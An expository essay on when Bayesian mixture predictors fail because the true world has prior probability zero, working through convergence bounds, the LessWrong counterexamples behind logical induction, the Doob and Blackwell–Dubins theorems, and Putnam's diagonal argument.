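# When the true world has prior probability zero: where Bayesian updating fails, and the logical-induction response

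## How a Bayesian mixture learns, and what probability zero means

Bayesian sequence prediction forecasts the next observation in a series from the earlier ones. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for what comes next. Each hypothesis also has a weight, which expresses how credible it is before any data arrive. The forecast is the weighted average of their predictions. After each observation, Bayes' rule moves weight toward the hypotheses that gave that observation a high probability. Statisticians and computer scientists use the method, and philosophers study it as a model of learning from experience.

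A Bayesian mixture has a strong guarantee of success if its prior gives the true world nonzero probability. Otherwise, its weighted average can keep missing a pattern as simple as "every even bit is 1", even when one of its hypotheses includes that pattern. One response is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. None of the strategies it uses gets all of mathematics right, but a strategy that does well on one part can correct the probabilities there.

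### Predicting one bit at a time

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a simple setting in which bits arrive one at a time, without end, and a predictor gives the probability that each bit will be a 1 before seeing it. The *world* is the whole infinite sequence or, if chance plays a part, the probability law that generates it. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a probability for each next bit, given the bits so far. The probability a hypothesis gives to a string is the product of the probabilities it gives to the string's successive bits. If a hypothesis treats every bit as an independent toss with a 0.9 chance of a 1, the string 110 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

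A *mixture prior* is a weighted average of hypotheses. Write ν₁, ν₂, … for the hypotheses and w₁, w₂, … for their weights, which are positive and sum to one. The mixture, ξ, gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

and its forecast of a 1 after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the probability of the lengthened string over that of the string so far. The same forecast comes out of a running average with changing weights. Each hypothesis's *posterior weight*, its share of the mixture after the data so far, follows a simple recursion:

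new weight = old weight × (the hypothesis's probability for the bit that occurred) ÷ (the mixture's probability for that bit)

Suppose a mixture gives weight 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, A and B. Under A, each bit is a 1 with probability 0.9, and under B, the bits are flips of a fair coin. The mixture's first forecast of a 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the first bit is a 1, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.643, B's falls to 0.357, and the next forecast of a 1 is 0.757. Suppose the second bit is a 0, which had probability 0.1 under A and 0.243 under the mixture. A's weight then falls to 0.643 × 0.1/0.243 = 0.265, below its starting value, and B's rises to 0.735.

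*Log loss* measures how well a predictor does. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the bit that occurred. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 0.693 if it was one half, and infinite if it was zero. A string's probability is the product of the forecast probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses on those bits add up to minus the logarithm of the string's probability. In the example, the mixture's loss was 0.357 on the first bit and 1.415 on the second. The total is 1.772, which is −ln 0.17, and 0.17 is the probability that the mixture initially assigned to the string 10.

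### The guarantee

It follows from the last identity that the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth if the prior gives the true infinite sequence some probability c above zero, as it does when a hypothesis of weight c predicts every bit with certainty. The probability of an initial segment can only fall as the segment grows, and it never falls below c. The mixture's total log loss, −ln ξ(x₁…xₙ), therefore never exceeds ln(1/c), however many bits arrive. Since the loss on each bit is non-negative, the total can stay bounded only if the losses shrink to zero, which means that the probability given to the bit that occurs approaches 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses the same argument to show that the probabilities the mixture places on wrong bits also sum to at most ln(1/c).

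With c = 1/1024, the ceiling is 6.93. Every bit to which the mixture gives a probability of one half or less adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so there can be at most ten such bits in the infinite sequence. By the same arithmetic, at most 65 bits can receive a probability of 0.9 or less. The bound does not limit when these bits occur, so the tenth bit with a probability of one half or less may come at position 50 or at position one billion.

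A companion result holds without any assumptions about the world. Sterkenburg proves in one line that, on every finite string x, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in it by at most ln(1/w), where w is ν's prior weight. The bound holds because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w·ν(x), so ξ(x) is at least w·ν(x). In the two-bit example, B's loss was 1.386 and the mixture's was 1.772. The gap of 0.386 is within the bound of ln 2 = 0.693.

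The result bounds only the difference between two total losses, so if the hypothesis's own total is infinite, the bound barely constrains any particular forecast. Sterkenburg notes that, for this reason or a similar one, a hypothesis in the mixture may converge to the correct bits on some sequence while the mixture does not. For example, a hypothesis that gives the right bit probability 1 − 1/t at time t converges, but its total loss is infinite.

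### Worlds with chance in them

If the world is a law such as a biased coin, no predictor can keep its total log loss finite, and the sensible comparison is with a predictor that knows the law. The condition for success becomes *dominance*. A prior dominates a hypothesis if it gives every finite string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it:

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x, with one w > 0 that serves for all of them.

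A mixture dominates each hypothesis in it, with w equal to that hypothesis's weight. If the prior dominates the true law μ, the mixture's expected excess loss over μ is at most ln(1/w), for any number of bits. Hutter states in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true chances also have a finite expected sum. The differences therefore go to zero with probability one. For binary data and w = 1/1024, the forecast probability of a 1 will be off by more than 0.1 fewer than 347 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

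These are averages over the sequences that the law could produce, and an unlucky sequence might do worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound that holds with high probability. Again for w = 1/1024, it limits the accumulated divergence between forecasts and true chances to about 213 with 99% probability, compared with 693 from a cruder argument based on the average.

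The guarantee can hold even when the true law is not one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Suppose a single hidden coin toss selects A or B, and the selected hypothesis then generates all the bits. The resulting law is neither A nor B, but a mixture of the two dominates it. Hutter also covers a true law outside the mixture whose total divergence from some hypothesis in it is at most k. In that case, the upper bound on the excess loss rises by k.

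### Three meanings of "probability zero"

People say that a Bayesian fails when the true world has prior probability zero. "Prior probability zero" can mean that a hypothesis has weight zero, that a single sequence has probability zero, or that the prior does not dominate the true law.

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's old weight by a ratio, so a weight of zero stays zero. For two competing hypotheses, QuantEcon's online lecture *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning* writes the posterior weight as π₀L/(π₀L + 1 − π₀), where π₀ is the prior weight and L is the factor by which the data favour the hypothesis. If π₀ is one in a thousand and L is a million, the posterior is 0.999, but if π₀ is zero, the posterior is zero for every L. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* says that nobody should give an event probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or probability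 1 unless logic shows it to be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the rule to mathematical statements, which should not get probability 0 until they are disproved or probability 1 until they are proved.

Yet forecasts can be good even when the true hypothesis has weight zero. Hutter uses the old example of ravens. Let θ be the fraction of ravens that are black, and spread the prior evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. The exact value θ = 1 then has weight zero, and no number of black ravens will raise it. But values just below 1 together have positive weight, and they make nearly the same forecasts. After n black ravens, the probability that the next is black is (n+1)/(n+2), or 0.999 for n = 1,000. However, the probability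 that the next thousand are all black is then only about one half, and the probability that all future ravens are black stays at zero. Giving "all ravens are black" half the prior weight fixes this, since its posterior weight after a thousand black ravens is 0.999.

The zero that attaches to a single sequence is milder still. A fair coin gives any particular string of n bits probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a million by the twentieth toss and shrinks toward zero, so every infinite sequence has probability zero, including the one that occurs. This does no harm if the world really is a fair coin and the mixture gives the fair coin positive weight, because the prior then dominates the true law and the forecasts settle at one half. No prior can avoid such zeros. Since probabilities sum to at most one, at most 1,024 sequences can each have probability 1/1024 or higher. A similar limit applies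 at every other positive threshold, so only countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences can have positive probability. Lindley's suggestion in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable therefore cannot extend to every infinite sequence within ordinary probability theory.

Learning can fail when the prior does not dominate the true law, because the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) can then grow without limit, and the mixture's excess loss can grow with it. The severity depends on how fast the ratio grows. Suppose the world is a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.7, and the mixture contains only A (0.9) and B (0.5). The posterior weight concentrates on B, which has a lower expected loss than A, and the forecast settles permanently at 0.5. The expected excess loss is about 83 after a thousand bits and keeps rising by about 0.082 per bit. An even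 prior over all possible biases also gives the exact value 0.7 a weight of zero and fails to dominate the true coin, because the ratio grows like √n. But by Hutter's formula for such continuous priors, the excess loss is only about 3.3 after a thousand bits and grows with half the logarithm of n, slowly enough for large errors to become very rare. Dominance therefore guarantees learning, but a prior without it may or may not learn.

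It matters that a single sequence has probability zero only if the world is a fixed sequence, with no chance in it. The true law then puts all its probability on that sequence. Dominance reduces to c > 0, so the prior fails to dominate the truth exactly when it gives the sequence probability zero. A predictor that always forecasts one half can therefore succeed or fail on the same string of bits, depending on whether its forecasts are judged against the chance of each bit or the bit itself. Much of the dispute over whether Bayesian learning is reliable is about how many worlds a prior can dominate. Convergence theorems guarantee success for almost every sequence, but they assume that the prior dominates the right worlds. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* also objects that the standard theory doesn't let the agent revise the prior's assumptions, even once they begin to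 look faulty.

### Posterior weight as wealth

The same mathematics describes a betting market, which makes it easier to see what Bayes' rule requires of a hypothesis. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) considers bettors with fixed beliefs who trade on each event at a price that balances purchases and sales. Each bettor sets stakes by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. The price then equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and after each event a bettor's wealth is multiplied by exactly the factor in Bayes' rule. A bettor's starting wealth therefore corresponds to a hypothesis's prior weight, current wealth to its posterior weight, and the price to the mixture's forecast.

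The worked update can also be expressed as a betting market in which A and B start with 0.5 each. Each bettor divides all its money between the two outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, so A stakes 0.45 on a 1 and 0.05 on a 0, while B stakes 0.25 on each. The stakes on a 1 total 0.70, which is its price. When a 1 occurs, those who bet on it split the pot of 1.00 in proportion to their stakes. A collects 0.45/0.70 = 0.643 and B collects 0.357, matching their posterior weights in the worked update. In a simulation with 100 such bettors, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that after an event had occurred in 10 of 15 trials, the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly, even though no bettor had changed its probabilities.

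In the betting market, the ln(1/c) bound follows from total wealth staying at 1. A bettor who starts with 1/1024 and is always certain and right can multiply their money by at most 1,024. Their money at least doubles each time the price of the correct outcome is one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times. A bettor who starts with nothing has nothing to stake and stays at nothing, which is Cromwell's rule again.

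Every hypothesis in this market must spread all its wealth over the two outcomes at every bit. In *The Bayesian Tyrant*, a parable, a king reforms a betting market by imposing a similar rule, that every bet must be a Kelly bet on valid probability estimates. Real bettors can stake less. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λ times their own probability plus (1 − λ) times the price. At λ = 0 they adopt the price and their wealth does not change. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture can't do this, because its forecast depends only on the past bits and not on the price. If it predicts the even bits very well but guesses the odd ones, its losses on the odd bits also reduce its influence on the price at the even bits.

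## Counterexamples worked by hand: mixtures that never learn a simple pattern

Three small mixtures show how a hypothesis's record on unrelated bits can stop the whole mixture from learning a simple pattern. All three come from the comments on cousin_it's *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 28 February 2018.

### The claim and its retraction

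The post proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each sentence of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, gets a number, and bit N is 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. A computer searches through all proofs in order of length. Each time it settles a sentence, it conditions the universal prior, Solomonoff's mixture over all computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more weight, on that bit, which changes the probabilities of all the other bits.

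cousin_it expected fast learning because the universal prior supposedly picks up any computable regularity. The post's first example was a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are hard to predict. On such a sequence, the prior would quickly become very certain that all future even bits are 1. It would also learn rules that connect bits, such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, then B is provable".

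Vanessa Kosoy asked in the comments which results supported this. She knew of *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which proves that one version of the universal prior learns computable sub-patterns and that another version can fail to. The theorem implies that if a computable rule makes bit i equal to a later bit j, the prior will predict bit j correctly once it has seen bit i. But as far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved that the prior gives the two bits the same probability before seeing either. A reasoner about mathematics needs that too, since two conjectures known to be equivalent should have the same probability while both are open.

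Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that the method would be useful even if it did learn. A short program could search all proofs up to some enormous length, print the answers it finds, and toss a coin for the rest. It would fit every revealed bit perfectly, so the posterior would consist almost entirely of programs like it, which are far too slow to be useful.

cousin_it accepted Kosoy's point and marked the claim as unproved. It had rested on an idea that seemed obvious: if a prior gives a hypothesis nonzero probability and all the data match the hypothesis, its posterior probability should rise to 1. A mixture of two hypotheses is enough to refute this.

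### Two hypotheses that are each half right

A mixture gives weight 1/2 to each of two rules. Under the even rule, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. Under the odd rule, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are fair coin flips. The data are all 0s, so they are always consistent with both rules.

Bit 1 is in an odd position, so the even rule assigns probability 1/2 to a 0 and the odd rule assigns probability 1. The mixture's forecast of a 0 is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. After a 0 is observed, the even rule's weight falls to (1/2 × 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3. At bit 2, the even rule assigns probability 1 to a 0 and the odd rule assigns probability 1/2, so the forecast is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A second 0 returns the even rule's weight to (1/3 × 1)/(2/3) = 1/2.

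Every later pair of bits repeats this cycle. The forecast of a 0 is 3/4 at each odd bit and 2/3 at each even bit, so the billionth bit gets the same forecast as the second. The statement "all even bits are 0" has the same probability as the even rule, because an endless run of fair flips has no chance of landing on 0 every time. That probability alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever, although no bit has contradicted the statement. Different starting weights change the numbers but not the cycle. If the even rule starts at 0.9, for example, its weight alternates between 0.9 and 0.818.

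The all-zero world has prior probability zero in this mixture. Each rule treats half of the first 2n bits as coin flips, so each gives 2n zeros a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and so does the mixture. That probability shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the guarantee for worlds of positive probability does not apply.

This failure is very narrow. Suppose the even bits are all 0 but an odd bit is a 1. The odd rule gave that 1 probability zero, so the odd rule's weight drops to zero, the even rule's weight rises to 1, and the mixture forecasts every later even bit correctly. The all-zero sequence is therefore the only sequence with all even bits 0 that defeats this mixture. If the even rule generated the data, the first ten odd bits would all be 0 with probability 1/1,024.

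Adding a third hypothesis, under which every bit is 0, fixes the problem. It assigns probability 1 to each observed bit, while the probability of the data under each of the two rules halves with every pair of bits. If the third hypothesis starts with a weight of 1% and the two rules split the rest evenly, its weight reaches 0.91 after 20 bits and 0.9999 after 40.

However, adding the all-zero hypothesis fixes only this case. Suppose the odd rule instead says that the odd bits follow some infinite sequence containing a 1, and the data has that sequence in the odd places and 0s in the even places. The first 1 rules out the all-zero hypothesis, and the other two hypotheses repeat the earlier cycle. Another hypothesis could fix that case too, but there are too many such sequences for any prior to include a separate hypothesis for each.

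### A well-informed hypothesis that makes the forecasts worse

cousin_it also gave a construction that works against any prior, P. Build a sequence S one bit at a time. Every even bit is 1, and every odd bit is whichever value P considers less likely, given the bits so far. Then define a hypothesis H that gives every odd bit of S probability 1 and treats the even bits as fair coin flips. The combined prior (P+H)/2 never learns that the even bits of S are all 1.

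The proof compares P and H just before the kth even bit. By then, k odd bits and k − 1 even bits have occurred. P gave each of those odd bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gave the string so far at most 2⁻ᵏ. H was certain and right on the odd bits and gave each even bit 1/2, so it gave the same string 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, at least twice as much. Since P and H started with equal weights, the posterior weight of H, written h, is at least 2/3. H gives the coming 1 a probability of 1/2, and P gives it at most 1. Therefore

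forecast of a 1 ≤ h × 1/2 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h/2 ≤ 2/3.

The argument assumes that the sequence begins with an odd bit. If it begins with an even one, the data so far contain equally many odd and even bits at each comparison, so h is only guaranteed to be at least 1/2, and the ceiling is 3/4.

Suppose that under P the odd bits are fair coin flips and the even bits are always 1. P alone would forecast every even bit perfectly. Adding H changes the forecast at every even bit to exactly 2/3 and improves the forecasts at the odd bits from 1/2 to 3/4. Over each pair of bits, the mixture gives the truth probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as P's 1/2 × 1, so the two total losses are equal after every pair. The bound on total loss from the previous section still holds, but it doesn't guarantee good forecasts on a sub-pattern, because good forecasts elsewhere can offset bad ones there.

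The result is worse if P does worse than chance on the odd bits. Suppose P gives each true odd bit a probability of 0.4 and is still certain about the even bits. H then gains a factor of 2.5 on P at each odd bit and loses a factor of 2 at each even bit, for a net gain of a factor of 1.25 per pair. After 20 pairs, just before the next even bit, H has a weight of 0.995 and the mixture's probability for a 1 is down to 0.502. A small starting weight for H only delays this. If H starts at 1%, its weight passes P's after 21 pairs.

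### False forecasts at no lasting cost

The construction with P and H was a reply to a harsher case that Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, had described earlier in the thread. In his world, every even bit is 1 and the odd bits form an uncomputable sequence. He added to the universal prior an uncomputable hypothesis, here called G, that predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty, so G steadily gains weight. Every so often, G assigns a 90% chance of 0 to an upcoming even bit. It loses weight when the bit turns out to be 1, regains it on later odd bits, and then makes the same error again.

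To see how often G can do this, we can compare it with a rival, R, which treats the odd bits as coin flips and is certain that every even bit is 1. Each odd bit doubles G's weight relative to R's. Each false forecast gives the true bit a probability of 0.1, which divides G's relative weight by 10. Suppose G makes a false forecast at every fourth even bit and is certain of a 1 at the others. Each full cycle then has four odd bits and one false forecast, so G's relative weight grows by a factor of 2⁴/10 = 1.6. With a false forecast at every third even bit, the factor would be 2³/10 = 0.8, and G's relative weight would shrink toward zero.

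The table follows a mixture of the two in which G starts with a weight of 1/1000.

| G's false forecast | Position in the sequence | G's weight just before | Mixture's forecast of the true bit, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 0.016 | 0.986 |
| 5th | 40 | 0.095 | 0.915 |
| 10th | 80 | 0.524 | 0.528 |
| 15th | 120 | 0.920 | 0.172 |
| 20th | 160 | 0.992 | 0.107 |

The forecast on these bits keeps falling toward 0.1. R describes the pattern correctly and starts with 99.9% of the weight, but it ends up with almost no influence.

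The factor of 1.6 depends on no other hypothesis in the mixture beating chance on the odd bits. If a competitor gave each true odd bit a probability of 0.8 and was certain of the even bits, G would gain only a factor of 1.25 on it per odd bit, or 2.44 over four, and would then lose a factor of 10. A competitor that predicted all the odd bits as well as G but made no false forecasts would eliminate G even faster.

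G can still mislead the mixture when a competitor is partly informed, if G makes false forecasts less often. Let P be all the other hypotheses combined, and suppose only that P gives the true world probability zero. P's probability for the data so far then shrinks toward zero, so G's weight approaches 1 over any long enough run without an error. If G makes one false forecast each time its weight passes 0.999, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of about 0.1 infinitely often. In Garrabrant's example, the odd bits are uncomputable, so the universal prior gives the world probability zero.

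Garrabrant wrote that if the universal prior does learn such patterns, this is due to the closure properties of its class of hypotheses and has nothing to do with how Bayes' rule combines them. A class is closed under an edit if the edited version of every member is also a member. The relevant edit here keeps a hypothesis's forecasts at the odd bits and replaces its forecasts at the even bits with a certain 1. Any computable hypothesis can be edited this way with a few extra instructions, so the universal prior also contains the edited version, at a somewhat lower weight. If Garrabrant's mixture contained the edited version of G at 1/1024 of G's weight, that version would gain a factor of 10 on G at each false forecast and overtake it after the fourth. The mixture has no such competitor because he added one uncomputable hypothesis without its edited versions.

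The counterexamples therefore leave open whether the universal prior, with no additions, learns what cousin_it first claimed it would, but they disprove the general principle behind the claim. Their hypotheses are also chosen to fit one particular sequence. If the odd bits came from coin flips and someone had written G down before the first toss, G would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting the first 20 odd bits right.

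### The same trouble in logic

Garrabrant had met this problem three years earlier, while trying to predict the output of slow computations. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant 2015) describes an algorithm that draws random programs, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all the answers computed so far. It then uses that program to guess a much later answer. Garrabrant had hoped the algorithm would select programs that give the best probabilities on a recognisable group of questions, but it selects programs for getting all the questions right together. In the comments on the post, one participant attributed the problem to Bayesian updating, which favours programs with a high joint score regardless of their scores on individual questions.

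A month later, Garrabrant published a worked example. Let f(n) be a bit that takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute and that no faster method can distinguish from a coin toss with a 1/3 chance of a 1. In the sequence to be predicted, each even position n holds f(n). Each odd position 2k+1 holds a 1 if f(2k+1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and a 0 if they agree. A fast predictor at position 2k+1 can compute neither value, so the right probability of a 1 there is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 10ᵏ, the right probability is 1/3.

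By the time a program reaches position 10ᵏ, it has enough time to compute f(2k+1). If the value is 0, the bits at positions 2k+1 and 10ᵏ must be equal, so a program that guesses them differently is sure to get one wrong. A program that repeats its old guess gets both right about 52% of the time, compared with 30% for a program that guesses afresh with the correct probability of 1/3. The algorithm therefore favours programs that repeat their old guess, and its probability of a 1 at position 10ᵏ is 4/9. If f(2k+1) is 1, it favours programs that reverse their old guess, and the probability is 5/9, so the probability never settles at 1/3. A program that computed the sequence exactly would avoid the problem, but the time limit rules it out, so the truth is again missing from the hypotheses.

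### Is this a complaint against Bayes?

cousin_it offered the mixture of P and H as an objection to Garrabrant. The construction works against any prior, so the complaint would apply to Bayesian reasoning in general, and cousin_it was reluctant to accept it because any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. The thought was a familiar one on LessWrong. Exactly ten years earlier, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, had argued that a mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". But his argument requires only that some process in the mind respond to evidence in the right direction. A method that gives more influence to successful forecasters would pass that test, even if it let them stay silent on some bits, which no hypothesis in a mixture can do.

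Garrabrant agreed that this was a complaint against Bayes, but only against using Bayes when the prior gives the real world probability zero. His condition is exact for worlds without chance, where some added hypothesis like G can keep spoiling the forecasts if and only if the prior gives the true sequence probability zero. A prior can still succeed in some worlds to which it gives probability zero. A mixture that contains R will almost surely learn the even bits if the odd bits are fair coin flips, although every individual sequence then has probability zero. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical for some classes of inductive problems and atypical for others.

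*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves a result for any set of laws, assuming that one of them generates the data. For any predictor, some mixture of countably many laws from the set has a long-run average log loss at least as good under every law in the set. If the truth is in the set and the prior is well chosen, a Bayesian mixture can therefore do as well as any other predictor by this measure. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) shows that this can fail when the truth is outside the set. For some sets, some predictor does as well as the best member, but every mixture, under every prior, does worse by a fixed amount per bit. Such sets must be uncountable, so this failure differs from the one in the LessWrong examples, which need only a few hypotheses. The mixture of P and H has a long-run average loss no worse than P's, so a test based on that average would miss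 the mixture's failure on the even bits.

Ryabko recommends choosing a set of laws large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if that makes good worst-case performance harder to achieve. Garrabrant argued that logic is too complicated for this, which is why logical induction lets hypotheses gain influence by predicting a sub-pattern well. He also said that adding uncomputable hypotheses to logical induction would not harm its predictions on such patterns. Kosoy later pursued the same aim with Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses, so that an agent can learn a property such as "every other bit is a 0" in a world it cannot fully learn.

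cousin_it finally asked for a simple description of the kind of object a logical inductor is, one that would show where it departs from Bayes. Garrabrant answered that there wasn't really one, although the method extends to bit sequences and to other collections of hypotheses. Kosoy suggested that it depends mainly on a collection of traders, the strategies that bet on sentences, and on a set of starting weights for them. She added that these weights cannot be read as a true prior, because understanding a single world may take more than one trader.

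## Convergence theorems, and proofs that no prior covers every world

Garrabrant limited his complaint about Bayes to priors that give the real world probability zero. The classical convergence theorems are limited in the same way, since they guarantee that a Bayesian learns the truth on every sequence except those in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The value of this guarantee depends on which worlds are in that set and whether a better prior would leave it empty.

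### What the theorems guarantee

Let P be a prior over infinite sequences of bits, and let H be a statement about the whole sequence, such as "every even bit is 1" or "the fraction of 1s settles above one half". Write Pₙ(H) for the probability of H after the first n bits. By a theorem that goes back to Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob, Pₙ(H) converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false, except on a set of sequences to which P gives probability zero. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, write Doob's version of 1953 in symbols as

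P{x : Pₙ(H) → I(x)} = 1,

where I(x) is 1 if H is true of the sequence x and 0 if it is false. The theorem covers any H that one can build from statements about finitely many bits, using "not" and countably many "and"s and "or"s. It also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability of an infinite list of incompatible events equals the sum of their probabilities.

The proof approximates H by a statement about finitely many bits, which is always possible. Choose a statement A about the first m bits such that P gives probability at most 1/10,000 to the sequences on which A and H differ. Once those m bits are known, A's truth value is settled, and Pₙ(H) can differ from it by no more than the current probability that A and H differ. That probability behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with 1/10,000 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching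 1/100. So the prior probability is at least 98.99% that Pₙ(H) stays within 0.01 of H's truth value from bit m onward. A closer approximation makes exceptions rarer but may need a much larger m.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about forecasts. Suppose a law Q generates the bits, and every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the conclusion as

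sup |P(A | first n bits) − Q(A | first n bits)| → 0, with Q-probability one,

where the supremum is the largest disagreement over all events A, including events in the infinite future. The predictions of P and Q are then said to merge.

A simple way to meet the condition is to have what the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in 1993. de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, defines it as the ability to write the prior as

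P = a·Q + (1 − a)·P′,

where a is above zero and P′ is some other probability law. This is the same as dominance, because if P dominates Q with the constant a, subtracting a·Q leaves 1 − a times another law. Blackwell and Dubins require slightly less. Suppose a hidden draw picks the kth sequence on a list with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the prior gives that sequence 3/4ᵏ. Every event that can happen has positive prior probability, so the predictions merge. But the ratio of the two probabilities is 2ᵏ/3, which has no upper limit, so the prior contains no grain of the true law.

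Kalai and Lehrer also defined *weak merging*, which requires agreement only about the next bit. A uniform prior over a coin's bias merges weakly with a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.7, because its forecasts settle at 0.7. It doesn't merge in the stronger sense, because the statement "the long-run fraction of 1s is exactly 0.7" has probability one under the true law and zero under the prior, and no data will change either number.

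### The all-zero sequence is one of the exceptions

The theorems are consistent with the first hand-worked counterexample, in which a mixture of the even rule and the odd rule is updated on a sequence of only 0s. The statement "all even bits are 0" is true, but its probability alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Doob's theorem allows this because the mixture gives the all-zero sequence probability zero.

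Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives the same division. If the even rule generates the bits, the mixture has a grain of truth of 1/2, so its forecasts merge with the even rule's with probability one. If the true law always produces a 0, the event "every bit is 0" has probability one under that law and zero under the mixture, so the theorem does not apply.

"With probability one" therefore means different things in the two theorems. Doob's theorem uses the prior's probabilities, so it shows only that the exceptions have probability zero under that prior. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem uses the true law's probabilities, but it applies only if the prior satisfies a condition involving that law.

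### When a prior can succeed without exception

Some questions, such as whether every even bit is 1, have a prior that settles them correctly on every sequence, including sequences to which it gives probability zero. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on a fair coin and half on a rule under which the even bits are always 1 and the odd bits are coin flips. Each even bit that is 1 doubles the odds in favour of the rule, and the odd bits leave the odds unchanged. After 20 even bits, all of them 1, the odds are over a million to one. A single even bit that is 0 refutes the rule permanently.

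How easily a prior converges to the true chances depends on whether the number of possible outcomes is finite. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) reviews David Freedman's results on independent trials with fixed but unknown chances. With finitely many outcomes, as with a coin or a die, a prior converges to the true chances if and only if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. A uniform prior over a coin's bias meets this condition whatever the bias is. With infinitely many outcomes, the condition is not enough, because for any two hypotheses about the chances, some prior meets it for the first yet comes to give the second a probability near 1 when the first is true. Some priors in this case still converge to the true chances whatever they are, but most priors, in a topological sense of "most", do not.

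Changing the weights can also change which sequences are exceptions. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, for some countable sets of hypotheses that include the true law, every infinite sequence is an exception under some choice of positive weights. Each choice still succeeds with probability one under the true law.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A prior is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Neth presents the argument as a recipe for building the troublesome sequence, D, from the prior itself:

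1. Write down a 0 as the first bit.
2. Use the prior to calculate the probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far.
3. If the probability is below 1/2, write down a 1. Otherwise, write down a 0.
4. Return to step 2.

After the first bit, the prior never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n + 1 bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole sequence probability zero. D is computable because the recipe uses only the prior's program. A program that can only approximate a probability may be unable to tell whether it is exactly 1/2, but it can calculate the probability to within 0.01 and act on the result. Each new bit then has a prior probability of at most 0.51, so the product still shrinks to zero.

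The sequence need not look complicated. For an even prior over the biases of a coin, the forecast of a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. The recipe gives:

| Position | Prior's forecast of a 1 | Bit of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 |

D alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the prior never predicts it better than a coin flip would. Neth notes that for a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, D is all 0s.

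Adding D to the prior solves the problem for D, but the new prior has its own diagonal sequence. If half the weight goes to the alternating sequence and half to the even prior over biases, the forecast of a 1 at the first position is 1/4. The new diagonal sequence therefore begins with a 1, which eliminates the alternating hypothesis at once. The next bit is a 0, and the sequence then alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever.

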